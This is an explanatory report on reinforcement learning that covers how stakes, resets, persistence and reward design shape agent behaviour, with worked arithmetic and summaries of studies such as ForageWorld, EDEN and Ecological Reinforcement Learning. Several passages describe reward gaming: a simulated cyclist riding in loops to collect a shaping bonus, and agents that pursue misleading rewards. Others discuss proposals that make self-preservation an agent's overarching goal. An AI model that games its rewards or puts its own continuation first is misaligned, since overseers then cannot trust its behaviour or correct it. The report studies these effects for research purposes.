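# Stakes, persistence and open-ended environments: how the design of a simulated world shapes what agents learn

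## What stakes, persistence and open-endedness mean for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, receives a numerical score for what happened, and changes itself to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers have used the method to train programs to play Go and backgammon, manipulate a Rubik's cube and manage the cooling of data centres. Because nobody tells the program which actions to take, its behaviour depends heavily on the world it practises in, especially on what lowers its score there and how long the effects of an action last.

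Some researchers suspect that artificial agents will not learn much of interest unless they have stakes (something to lose) and persistence (a world that does not reset). On this view, most training worlds are too forgiving. A program learning a video game can lose thousands of times and start again each time, whereas an animal can starve, and its surroundings do not reset after a mistake. The idea is appealing but hard to assess, because there are several kinds of stakes and several kinds of persistence, and an experiment that supplies one kind may lack the others.

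### An animal on a grid

A simple example is an animal living on a grid of cells, some of which hold berry bushes. At each step it can move to a neighbouring cell or eat, and each step uses one unit of its stored energy. Berries refill this store, and the animal dies when it reaches zero. A stripped bush takes a few hundred steps to grow back.

The agent is the part of the animal that makes choices. Everything it cannot change at will belongs to the environment, which by convention includes the animal's stomach. At each step the agent observes something (say, the nearby cells and its energy level), acts, and receives a new observation and a reward. The policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The policy is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

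The reward is a number, and the designer decides what earns it. One designer might give a point per berry, another might give a point for every step the animal survives, and a third might give only a penalty at death. Animals can learn different behavior under these three schemes, even though the schemes seem to have the same purpose.

What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards usually discounted:

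G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, delaying a berry by a hundred steps cuts its worth to about 37 percent. With γ at 0.9, the same delay leaves it worth almost nothing, and an animal that learns under that setting will be short-sighted whatever the world is like. The value of a situation is the return an agent can expect from it, given its policy. One common way to train a policy is to let the animal act, compare the return that followed each action with the value of the situation, and adjust the weights so that actions that did better than expected become more probable.

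Most training happens in episodes, which are bounded runs of the task. After each episode, a reset returns the animal to its starting cell with a full store and puts the berries back on every bush. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that standard methods rely heavily on these resets. Typical algorithms run through thousands or millions of trials, and common simulated tasks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, or every few seconds to few minutes of activity. A continuing task never ends or resets. Its undiscounted rewards can add up without limit, so researchers either discount them or have the agent maximise its average reward per step.

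Resets can be treated as a matter of degree. Sharma and colleagues write the chance of a reset at any one step as ε, so the agent acts for 1/ε steps on average between resets. Ordinary episodic training has an ε between 0.001 and 0.01. A person who rescues a stuck robot every few hours or days corresponds to a reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, and full autonomy means an ε of zero. The lower ε is, the more irreversible mistakes harm the agent. In their example, a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach and then has no way to bring it back. On the grid, the equivalent would be an animal that tramples the last bush within walking distance.

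### What failure costs

The stakes in a situation are the expected return an agent would lose by failing, which is the value of its current situation minus the value of the situation it would be in after failing. Suppose the well-fed animal's situation has a value of 60. If starvation ends the episode, the animal gets no further reward, so the stakes are 60. If the animal instead reappears at once on another cell with a full store and no penalty, the value after death might be 58, and the stakes would be only 2, even though the two deaths would look the same on a screen.

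Stakes in this sense are common. A chess program that blunders its queen, for example, loses a lot of expected return. Writers who call for stakes often mean something narrower. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) names two constraints that come with having a body: vulnerability, meaning that disturbances to the body affect an agent's ability to maintain itself, and mortality, the constant possibility that self-maintenance will fail altogether. The grid animal faces only mortality, though a thorn bush that slowed it down for a while would add vulnerability. Chess involves neither, so a result about chess programs can bear on stakes in the broad sense without affecting the argument about mortality.

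### Three things called persistence

The word persistence causes more trouble, because it can refer to the world, to the agent's body or to the learning.

A world persists when nothing resets it. If the animal strips a bush, the bush stays bare until it regrows, whatever happens to the animal in the meantime. A body persists when the agent keeps its condition and possessions, such as its energy, its injuries and a hoard of berries, from one stretch of activity to the next. One can persist without the other. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) describes a training world that persists when the agent's body does not. The agent steers a cell that grows by swallowing smaller ones. When a bigger cell swallows the agent's, the agent starts over as a small cell, but the bigger cell keeps the mass it gained and may still be nearby.

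Learning persists when an agent keeps changing its policy for as long as it exists, rather than being trained and then put to use with a fixed policy. This is usually called continual learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines it formally by treating any agent as if it were switching among a set of simpler behaviours as its experience grows. These behaviours could be, for instance, all the possible settings of a network's weights. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all of the best agents for it never stop switching. The paper contrasts this with Go, where an agent that has mastered the game no longer needs to learn.

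That definition doesn't require a world without resets, and Sharma and colleagues note that much of the research on continual learning still uses episodes. An agent can also practise in a world that never resets and still end up with a fixed policy. Sharma and colleagues distinguish two ways of judging a household robot that has learned unattended. One is to measure how well its final policy cleans a messy home, and the other is to measure how clean the home stayed over the robot's whole working life. Only the second takes into account the mistakes the robot made while learning.

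The comparison with animals is limited because an agent's policy survives the agent's death. When the grid animal starves, the training program adjusts the network's weights, which are stored outside the simulated body, and uses them in the next animal. In Neural MMO, a survival game that OpenAI built for training agents, the experiments covered up to 100 million lifetimes, with 128 agents alive at once on each of 100 servers, and all the agents in one population shared the same weights. The game's environment never resets and its agents can die of hunger or thirst, but no single death is a disaster for the learner, because it provides data showing that some series of choices cut the rewards short. A real animal learns nothing from its own death, but the death changes the make-up of the population. Training over millions of lives therefore resembles natural selection at least as much as it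 resembles an animal's own learning.

*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent whose position is closer to the animal's. The agent collects all its training experience in a single run that continues indefinitely. If it wanders into a part of the world where it finds no reward, it is not reset to a better starting point.

### Open-endedness and emergent strategies

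An agent can stop learning even in a world that persists. If the grid has enough bushes and nothing else, the animal will work out a decent foraging route and then repeat it forever. People who want agents to keep improving therefore also look for open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. Flicking through television channels isn't open-ended, because each channel may be a surprise but the earlier ones don't help anyone predict the next.

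Other definitions stress growth. Hamon (2025), in *Towards open-ended dynamics in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence*, describes open-ended systems as those that continually generate more diverse and more complex structures, with natural evolution, human skill and culture as examples. According to *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), the field still lacks a rigorous definition. This report uses the working definition until it discusses formal attempts alongside systems that generate their own tasks.

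Open-endedness and persistence do not imply each other. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines an open-ended system as one that steadily produces novel and learnable challenges, and a designer can deliver such challenges in short episodes. For example, an endless supply of new one-minute puzzles, with nothing carried over between them, could be open-ended without being persistent.

An emergent strategy is a behaviour that training or evolution produces even though it is not explicitly rewarded. In Neural MMO, agents earn one point for each tick they stay alive and nothing for exploring, but OpenAI found that they covered more of the map as the number of agents living alongside them rose, because food is harder to find in crowded areas. By this definition, even eating is emergent in an animal rewarded only for survival. The cases people find interesting take more steps to produce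 a benefit or involve other agents, such as leaving some berries on a bush so that it recovers sooner, or guarding the bush.

### From artificial life to reinforcement learning

The idea that competition for scarce resources might produce clever behaviour on its own is older than modern reinforcement learning. It took shape in artificial life, a field that studies living processes partly by simulating them. The computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field in 1986. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, in which short computer programs copied themselves, with occasional mutations, and competed for processor time and memory. Ray gave them no other task. Programs that copied themselves efficiently became common, and parasites soon appeared. These were shorter programs that had lost their own copying instructions and ran those of their neighbours.

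Larry Yaeger developed Polyworld in the same period, and it was closer to the animal on the grid. Its creatures had simulated vision, moved around a flat landscape, and had to eat to keep up their energy. They could also fight and mate. Their genes specified the wiring of a small neural network that kept adjusting during each creature's life, so the population evolved while individuals learned. In 1993, Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown developed Avida at Caltech. Like Tierra, it used self-copying programs, but it let the experimenter give extra processor time to those that carried out chosen logical operations, which brought back something like a reward.

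These worlds had about as much stakes and persistence as a simulation can offer. Programs and creatures died for good, their descendants inherited whatever state the world was in, and in Tierra no designer had written down a goal. Yet the results have not so far kept growing in complexity. Hamon, who works in this tradition and is sympathetic to it, concedes that researchers remain far from reproducing truly open-ended processes in simulation. Stakes and persistence together are therefore not sufficient for open-endedness, though this history does not show whether they are necessary.

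Machine learning, meanwhile, took the approach Hamon calls top-down, which is to choose an objective, engineer a system to meet it, and measure how well it does. The two traditions have since moved closer together. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, made one of the prominent calls to give agents longer lives, and they made it from within reinforcement learning. They complain that language models have mostly had short exchanges from which little or nothing carries over. They want agents that live in a continuing stream of experience, such as a health adviser that follows one person's sleep and diet for months and learns from the results. Their argument is based on long-term goals and adaptation over time, and does not involve mortality.

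### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that agents need stakes and persistence can mean that agents cannot learn interesting behaviour without them or, more weakly, that these features change which behaviour agents learn.

Few people assert the strong form, but several come close. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* warns that agents shielded from vulnerability and mortality may be ill-equipped to look after themselves or others in open-ended environments. *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (2021) argues that mortality drives human creativity, industriousness and morality, and says it is unclear whether artificial agents would acquire these without self-preservation as an overarching goal. In *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, Horibe and Yoshida (2024) propose a "mortal agent" whose one basic objective is to keep its internal state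 within a liveable range, and they expect other goals and a working model of the world to develop from that objective. The idea is appealing because the agent's goals would come from its own needs rather than from a designer.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) replies that even if every intelligent agent known so far is a living organism, intelligence need not require life. It treats staying alive as a task difficult enough to require intelligence. The crux seems to be whether mortality contributes anything beyond that difficulty. If it doesn't, any hard enough task should work just as well, even when it resets every few minutes.

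AlphaZero appears to be a counterexample to the strong form of the claim. The program learned by playing against itself, starting every game from the same position, and discovered new strategies in chess and Go that, as Silver and Sutton recall, changed the way people play. A defender can answer that board games are closed problems, and Silver and Sutton agree that agents of that generation never moved from simulation to the open-ended real world. But this answer narrows the claim to general competence in open-ended settings. An agent that trained only on short, resettable tasks and coped well in a long run where its mistakes were permanent would be evidence against the narrower claim.

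Testing the weak form requires controlled comparisons. Two agents should have the same learning algorithm, network, reward and amount of experience, and differ only in whether their world resets or in the consequences of failure. Both should then face the same test. Co-Reyes and colleagues do this by varying the training world and always evaluating in the original, unmodified one. Clean comparisons are still difficult, because removing resets also changes how many different situations an agent sees, and making death more serious often means rewriting the reward. Unwelcome effects also support the weak form. An agent that gets stuck in a corner because its world doesn't reset has learned something different, just as an agent that learns to plan ahead has.

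The best test cases are behaviours that benefit an agent only if the world persists. Suppose a berry bush needs 500 steps to recover if an animal strips it bare, but only 50 if the animal leaves a few berries. Leaving berries gains the animal nothing if its world resets every 40 steps, but a good deal if its world never resets and its discount factor is high enough for the later berries to count. If only the animal in the persistent world showed restraint, with everything else equal, persistence would be the natural explanation.

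## How the cost of dying follows from the reward

Comparing two training worlds requires measuring how much an agent in each would lose by dying. When the rewards are simple, this takes a few lines of arithmetic, and the result is sometimes not what the designer intended.

### The value of staying alive

Suppose the grid animal earns one point for every step it lives, as agents in Neural MMO do, and nothing can kill it. Its return is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If the animal instead has a 1 percent chance of dying after each step, it collects later points only if it survives, so its expected return falls to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Because γ is multiplied by the chance of surviving each step, a constant risk of death has the same effect as heavier discounting.

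Death ends the rewards, so it is worth zero. The stakes are therefore 100 in the safe world and about 50 in the dangerous one. In a maze, designers often subtract a point per step so that the agent hurries to the exit, which ends the episode. If the same penalty applies in a world where death also ends the episode, an endless life at −1 per step is worth −100 and death is still worth zero, so the animal gains 100 points by dying.

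The stakes also determine which risks are worth taking. Suppose a bush near a predator's den offers extra berries worth g points, and visiting it adds a probability p of death. The animal does better to go if

g > γ × p × (value if alive − value after death)

The part in brackets is the stakes. The table shows the smallest gain that justifies a 1 percent risk of death in several versions of the world.

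| World | Value if alive | Value after death | Smallest gain worth a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 per step, death is final | 100 | 0 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a 1% chance of death at every step anyway | 50 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The same as the first, with γ at 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| +1 per step, respawn after 10 steps without reward | 100 | 90 | 0.09 |
| +1 per step, immediate respawn | 100 | 100 | 0 |
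| −1 per step, death is final | −100 | 0 | −0.99 |

An animal that is already in danger accepts an extra risk for half the usual gain, because it has less future to lose. A short-sighted animal accepts it for about a tenth of the usual gain. Respawning has a similar effect. If the animal returns unharmed after d steps, it loses only the rewards of those steps, so the stakes shrink to zero as d does. Designers can restore the stakes by making the agent come back worse off, as in the cell-swallowing game of Mohamed and colleagues, where it returns small. In the last row the threshold is negative, so the animal would give up almost a point for a 1 percent chance of dying.

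### Why the sign of the reward matters

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this result for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected return. The probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Earlier work had not interpreted this shortfall, but Martin and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the agent has died and will make no next observation.

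They show that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state that always gave a reward of zero. Two theorems follow for an agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1 and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

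Subtracting 1 from every reward normally makes no difference to behaviour, because in a task that never ends it lowers the return of every policy by the same amount. Here the behaviour flips because the reward for death stays at zero while all the others fall. If the designer includes death as an explicit state and lowers its reward too, the agent's preferences don't change. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the flip as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard.

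AIXI itself has to learn what its environment is like. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that there was no risk, because only its own death could show otherwise. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero, even if the path is dangerous. It may still believe that other actions would kill it. For example, an agent that has always kept away from a cliff has no reason to revise its belief that going over the edge would be fatal.

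Ordinary training avoids this trap because one policy can learn from thousands of deaths. An agent with only one life would not have those deaths to learn from, which is a problem for the idea that mortality by itself teaches caution.

### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Food may come too rarely for an untrained agent to learn from it, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The agent may then learn to collect the small rewards and neglect the task. In one early experiment, a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for heading towards a goal and learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting it.

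Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. On the grid, the potential might be higher the closer the animal is to a bush. Whenever the animal moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward then leaves the best policy unchanged, because when the animal walks away from the bush, it loses the reward it gained by approaching. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling all the rewards, any other kind of bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some environment.

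The proof works by adding up the bonuses over a run of N steps. Each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first and the last:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent cannot change its first state. In a run that never ends, the term for the last state shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded, a condition stated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In a run that ends, the term remains, and the agent may be able to choose its last state.

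Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. For any γ above about 0.1, shaping makes the ending with no reward score higher. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops fixes this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuitive explanation that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential.

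If every state has a potential of −100 and γ is 0.99, then F is −99 + 100, or one point per step. Adding a survival bonus of one point per step therefore doesn't change the goal in a world that never ends. But if the animal can die, the rule about endings requires death to have a potential of zero, so F on the fatal step is 0 + 100. To be neutral, the survival bonus would have to include 100 points at death, to make up for the points the animal will no longer earn. Designers leave out those 100 points because they want death to reduce the animal's total reward. In a world with death, then, a survival bonus changes the goal, and so does a death penalty.

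Safe bonuses can still greatly affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, these bonuses have the same effect as changing the learner's initial value estimates.

### Rewards tied to bodily needs

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive rewards from the state of an animal's body. They describe the body by a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose level and temperature, each with an ideal value h*. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its ideal state:

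D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward is the amount by which an event reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

The exponents n and m determine how strongly needs build up and interact. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal three units short of energy has a drive of 9. Eating a berry that restores one unit lowers the drive to 4, so the animal earns 5 points. It earns only 1 point for the same berry if it is one unit short, and loses a point if it is already full. If it is three units short of both energy and water, it earns about 2.9 points. Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n > m > 1 to reproduce animal behavior, including how hunger makes food more rewarding.

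They prove that when γ is below 1, the policy that earns the most discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of drives. The shaping theorem shows why. If −D is the potential, the reward is a potential-based bonus minus a penalty of (1 − γ) × D(after) at every step. The bonus can't affect which policy is best, so the animal does best by keeping the penalty low, which it does by staying near its ideal state. When γ is 1, the penalty disappears and only the first and last states count. The animal could then go hungry all day without losing any reward, as long as it ate in the evening.

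The formula doesn't specify a penalty for death. If the run ends when the animal starves, an animal that can only expect to get hungrier would do better to die early, since every increase in drive is a negative reward. To discourage dying, a designer has to treat a dead body as very far from ideal or add a separate penalty.

### ForageWorld

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, used a simpler reward based on bodily needs in ForageWorld, a simulated world for studying agents with methods from animal research. The agent has four needs, which are health, food, drink and energy, and its reward at each step is

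0.1 × (1 + number of needs above half − number of needs below half)

The researchers say the agent is rewarded only while all four needs are above half of their maximum, but their equation gives 0.5 with all four above half, 0.3 with one below and 0.1 with two below. The reward is negative only when three or four are below. They set γ to 0.99, so keeping all four needs above half forever would be worth 50. Staying alive forever with three needs below half would be worth −10, which is worse than death.

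The world is a grid of 96 by 96 cells, and the agent sees a 9 by 11 window of it. The agent eats cows, which appear at fixed places and wander slowly. Eating them empties a patch for a while, so the agent has to move on and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators chase the agent when they see it. It has to sleep to recover energy, and it can't move while asleep. A life can last up to 100,000 steps but usually ends sooner. After each death, the agent starts again in a newly generated arena, so its changes to the world can persist within a life but not into the next.

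The main agents had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and trained for 3 billion steps. In a new arena, trained agents first made widening loops out from the starting point and back, then switched to fairly direct trips between patches they had found. In a later essay with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) say they had not expected such structured exploration, because the reward included no incentive to explore.

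The researchers analysed 7,978 decisions by five agents about which patch to return to. Agents strongly preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen many cows. They were slightly less likely to return to places where they had met predators or had already eaten a lot. Agents without recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner, so remembering the arena helped agents survive.

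The evidence for planning is weaker. A simple decoder could use the network's internal activity to estimate, with better than chance accuracy, where the agent would be 50 to 100 steps later. But the researchers had also trained these agents to report their position relative to the starting point. Without that objective, the agents moved in much the same way, but the decoder's accuracy fell to chance. The survival reward alone seems to have been enough to produce the foraging pattern, but not an internal signal that the decoder could detect. Even the successful decoding might not require planning, because an agent at the edge of the map will probably be nearer the middle a hundred steps later.

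ForageWorld shows that this kind of foraging can emerge from a reward for staying healthy. But the researchers did not train a comparison group for which dying had no cost, so the results don't establish whether the cost of dying was responsible. Long lives and food patches that run out might have been enough to produce this foraging.

### How long an agent can go without food

*EDEN* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) varied how soon an agent dies if it does nothing. In its survival worlds, agents hunt pigs, collect water and can make a torch to see at night. Food and water stores have the same upper limit, called the life-limit, and an agent that does nothing lives for exactly that many steps.

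Chen and colleagues trained agents with life-limits of 50, 100 and 150. Agents with higher limits lived longer, but their performance could be more erratic. The researchers attribute this to misleading examples in a forgiving world, where an agent can live a long time despite poor decisions. The longer lifetimes are weak evidence of learning, since an idle agent would also live 100 steps longer with a limit of 150 than with 50.

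Their comparison of three reward schemes is more informative. The first rewarded every action, the second rewarded only eating and drinking, and the third gave only a fixed penalty at death. The results differed little with a life-limit of 100 but a great deal with a limit of 300, and Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding every action is usually better when limits are high. Discounting may be part of the reason. With γ at 0.99, a penalty 50 steps away keeps about 61 percent of its weight, but one 300 steps away keeps only about 5 percent. An agent that can go a long time without food may therefore get very little signal that it should eat.

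Rewarding every action is also risky, because misleading rewards can outweigh what the agent loses by dying. When Chen and colleagues changed some of these rewards to mislead the agent, its lifetime soon fell sharply, while its total reward fell only a little.

### Whether stakes discourage exploration

One objection to stakes is that an agent with a lot to lose will avoid trying anything new. The writer Gwern Branwen makes this argument in *Free-Play Periods for RL Agents* with the example of Dactyl, a robot hand that OpenAI trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Each episode starts with the cube in the hand, and dropping it brings a penalty and ends the episode. The system might learn a lot about its particular hand by stretching and shaking it for a few seconds, but it never learns to do this because it would drop the cube.

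Gwern proposed setting all rewards to zero for a fixed period at the start of each episode. The agent could still learn which experiments are useful, because good ones would help it earn more later. Gwern knew of nobody who had tried this.

According to the formulas above, setting the rewards to zero during free play does not remove the stakes. If 50 steps of free play remain and the rest of the episode is worth 100 points once rewards resume, an agent that drops the cube for good still loses 0.99⁵⁰ × 100, or about 60 points. Free play does let the agent spend time on experiments without giving up reward. Gwern recognises the problem of irreversible mistakes, and one of the suggested solutions is to reset the environment when free play ends. The agent could then drop the cube and lose only the rest of its practice time, though such a reset works only in simulation.

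Exploration can be worthwhile even when the stakes are high. Suppose an experiment kills the agent with probability p and otherwise raises all its later rewards by a fraction f. It is worth trying when (1 − p)(1 + f) > 1, or roughly when f > p. This condition does not depend on the value of the agent's life, because a more valuable future increases both the loss from dying and the gain from the discovery. A separate penalty for failure, like Dactyl's penalty for dropping the cube, does not cancel out in this way, so it discourages exploration.

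This condition describes the best policy, which a beginner may never find. An untrained agent is too unskilled to benefit from what it discovers, so it faces the risks of exploring well before it gets the benefits. The ForageWorld agents seem to have gone through such a stage, since they stayed near their starting point for long periods early in training and began to travel widely only later. Staying put was also dangerous in that world, because an agent that doesn't know where to find food will starve. Dactyl faced no such pressure, because it began every episode with the cube in its hand.

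### Rewards that evolve

*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) studies agents whose rewards can change from one generation to the next. The agents are simple creatures that eat plants, reproduce and die, and they all share one policy. At first they earn 0.3 points per unit of food, 1 point per offspring and 0.3 points per coin collected, and they lose 1 point if they die before their maximum age. The coins are useless, and collecting them takes time away from eating and reproducing.

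Bailey then steadily increased the supply of coins from 10 to more than 100 every ten seconds. With fixed rewards, every population died out. Continued learning only delayed the collapse, and letting the creatures' physical traits evolve did not prevent it either. Bailey notes that collecting fewer coins could have earned the creatures more reward even under the original scheme, because they would have lived longer and had more offspring. The populations collapsed before they learned this. There was no reset after extinction, so persistence made the problem harder to solve.

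In other runs, mothers passed on modified rewards. Each mother inherited an expectation of how much she would earn from an activity by a given age. If she had earned more than that, her offspring received a slightly larger reward for the activity, and if she had earned less, they received a smaller one. Creatures that collected many coins tended to have fewer offspring, so low rewards for coins spread through the population. About 80 percent of populations survived, and the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to between 0.03 and 0.04 on average.

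When physical traits could also evolve, 75 percent of populations survived a slow increase in coins, but none survived a fast one. When Bailey made the coins strongly poisonous, every population died out.

Mothers could change every reward except the penalty for early death, which stayed at −1. Its weight relative to the other rewards still changed a great deal. It cancelled out the reward from about three coins at the start, and eventually from about thirty in the populations that survived.

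## Learning without resets in the Ecological Reinforcement Learning experiments

Removing resets can make a world harder to learn in, even if nothing in it dies. Co-Reyes and colleagues tested this by training otherwise identical agents with and without resets.

### Five tasks

The experiments also varied the training worlds' environment shaping and dynamism. Environment shaping makes a world easier or more helpful at first without changing the reward. Dynamism is how much the world changes regardless of what the agent does.

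| Task | What the agent must do | Environment shaping | Dynamism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Pick up an axe, then catch a deer | Some deer walk towards the agent | Deer move at random more often |
| Scavenging | Find food and avoid predators | Food appears close by early on | Predators move at random more often instead of giving chase |
| Salad-making | Gather lettuce and carrots and combine them | Ingredients appear close by | Ingredients grow at random places more often |
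| Factory | Get wood and metal from workers and make an axe | Workers tend to approach the agent | Workers move at random more often |
| Unity food collector | Eat green spheres and avoid poisonous red ones | Spheres appear closer to the agent | Spheres move faster |

The first four tasks take place on an 8 by 8 grid, and the agent sees the 5 by 5 block of cells around it. It carries one object at a time and combines two by dropping one onto the other. The fifth task comes from a public toolkit and has continuous movement.

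The agent earns 100 points each time it completes a task. With resets, it starts again after completing the task or after 200 steps. Co-Reyes and colleagues tried five step limits, and 200 worked best. They trained ten agents per condition from different random seeds and tested each on 100 randomly generated worlds with no shaping or dynamism. The tests were too short to reveal habits that help only over a long life, such as sparing a berry bush.

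### Stuck in the corner

On the salad-making task, agents trained in a static world without resets solved none of the test worlds, while agents trained with resets solved 12 percent. Co-Reyes and colleagues report that training without resets was harder on the other tasks too.

The agents without resets often got stuck in corners or in areas with no resources. An agent can walk out of a corner, so it probably stayed because of what it had learned. Each agent began by acting at random, and the share of random actions fell to 10 percent over the first 9,000 steps. In the factory task, a purely random agent needed 908 steps on average to earn its first reward, so a learning agent may well have found only a handful of rewards in those 9,000 steps. Its value estimates would then be little better than guesses. If they slightly favoured moving left, it would walk to the left wall and mostly stay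 there. An agent with resets can make the same mistake, but it gets a new start within 200 steps.

The salad-making task may exaggerate the harm of learning without resets. Dynamism in that task is the rate at which ingredients grow, and Co-Reyes and colleagues set it to zero in their static worlds. If that means nothing regrew, an agent without resets could have used up its ingredients, while every reset would have restocked the world for the other agents.

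### An easier start

In the shaped hunting world, some deer walk towards the agent and others run away. The agent catches the easy deer first, which leaves only the hard ones. The agent's own progress therefore makes the task harder, and nobody has to decide when to raise the difficulty. In a web summary of the work, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) describe a similar case in which an agent eats the apples within easy reach, learns that apples are worth having, and later has to climb a ladder for more.

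"Ecological Reinforcement Learning" compared environment shaping with two kinds of reward shaping. One subtracted 0.01 points per step for each unit of distance to the next object the agent needed, and added a point for picking up an object. The other gave one point for picking up an object and took away 100 for dropping it. Agents trained with environment shaping did better in the unmodified test worlds on all the tasks, most clearly in the hunting and factory tasks.

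The failures of reward shaping were easy to recognise. In hunting, an agent trained with the distance penalty walked to the axe and then to the deer without touching either. One trained with the drop penalty picked up the axe and then stood still. By contrast, an agent trained with environment shaping missed its deer, tried again and caught it.

Co-Reyes and colleagues argue that reward shaping changed which policy is best. That explanation fits the drop penalty well, because making an axe in the factory requires dropping one material onto the other, and a penalty on that drop would cancel the whole reward. It fits the distance penalty less well, because on an 8 by 8 grid that penalty totals at most 14 points over 100 steps, while one completed task earns 100. The agent more likely learned to follow objects around before it had discovered the larger reward. Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based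 reward shaping preserves the best policy, but neither scheme has that form, so the comparison does not show whether environment shaping would beat well-designed reward shaping.

Environment shaping also takes effort, because someone has to build the helpful world. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal use the term more broadly, to include the design of observations, actions and rewards, and argue that this design work is the main bottleneck in training robots in simulation.

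### Reaching the states that matter

Co-Reyes and colleagues explain their results with a quantity called the mismatch coefficient. For each state of the world, divide the share of time the best policy would spend there by the share the learner currently spends there. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios:

M = max over states s of (best policy's time in s) / (learner's time in s)

Suppose an expert hunter spends 5 percent of its time standing next to a deer with an axe in hand, and a beginner spends 0.005 percent. The ratio is 1,000, so M is at least 1,000. A known upper bound on the training needed grows with the square of M, because an agent can't learn what to do in situations it almost never encounters.

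Suppose each of the three stages of hunting takes three correct moves in a row and the agent picks at random among six actions. It would need about 10 million (6⁹) attempts on average to complete all nine moves. If the world first contains food that is ready to eat, then axes close at hand, and only later the full task, the agent has to find just one stage at a time by chance, which takes about 648 (3 × 6³) attempts in total.

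The bound applies to a different learning algorithm from the one in the experiments, so it explains the results only loosely, but the measurements are consistent with it. In the factory, a random agent's average wait for its first reward fell from 908 steps to 407 with environment shaping and to 657 with dynamism alone, although the wait varied widely between runs in every case.

### Why a changing world helps

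Dynamism raised performance a great deal, although it doesn't guide the agent toward any particular outcome. Co-Reyes and colleagues report that agents trained in a dynamic world scored 70 percent in testing if they had trained without resets and 95 percent if they had trained with them. Agents trained in a static world without resets scored 0 percent. The researchers don't name the task when they compare the 70 and 0 percent scores, but the 0 percent matches their result for salad-making. Dynamism helped less in hunting, where they describe dynamic training without resets as almost as effective as training with resets.

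Ecological Reinforcement Learning calls this effect a soft reset. A deer may wander up to an agent stuck in a corner, so the agent faces a situation it would otherwise have had to go and find. The experiments measured the effect by how widely a random agent's experience was spread over the possible states of the factory, including the positions of the workers. The spread was equivalent to about 490 equally common states when the workers never moved at random, and about 4,400 when they did so 10 percent of the time.

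In the factory, coverage was slightly higher still when the workers moved at random half the time. But where Co-Reyes and colleagues compared test scores, a change probability of 0.5 gave worse results than 0.1. They suggest that too much random change makes long sequences of actions hard to learn.

Ecological Reinforcement Learning also tested an exploration method called RND in the factory, which adds a bonus for observations unlike those the agent has seen before. With this bonus but without dynamism or environment shaping, the agent still struggled, which suggests that wider coverage is not all that matters. One possible reason is that a novelty bonus rewards the agent for going somewhere new, whereas moving workers bring the materials it needs within reach.

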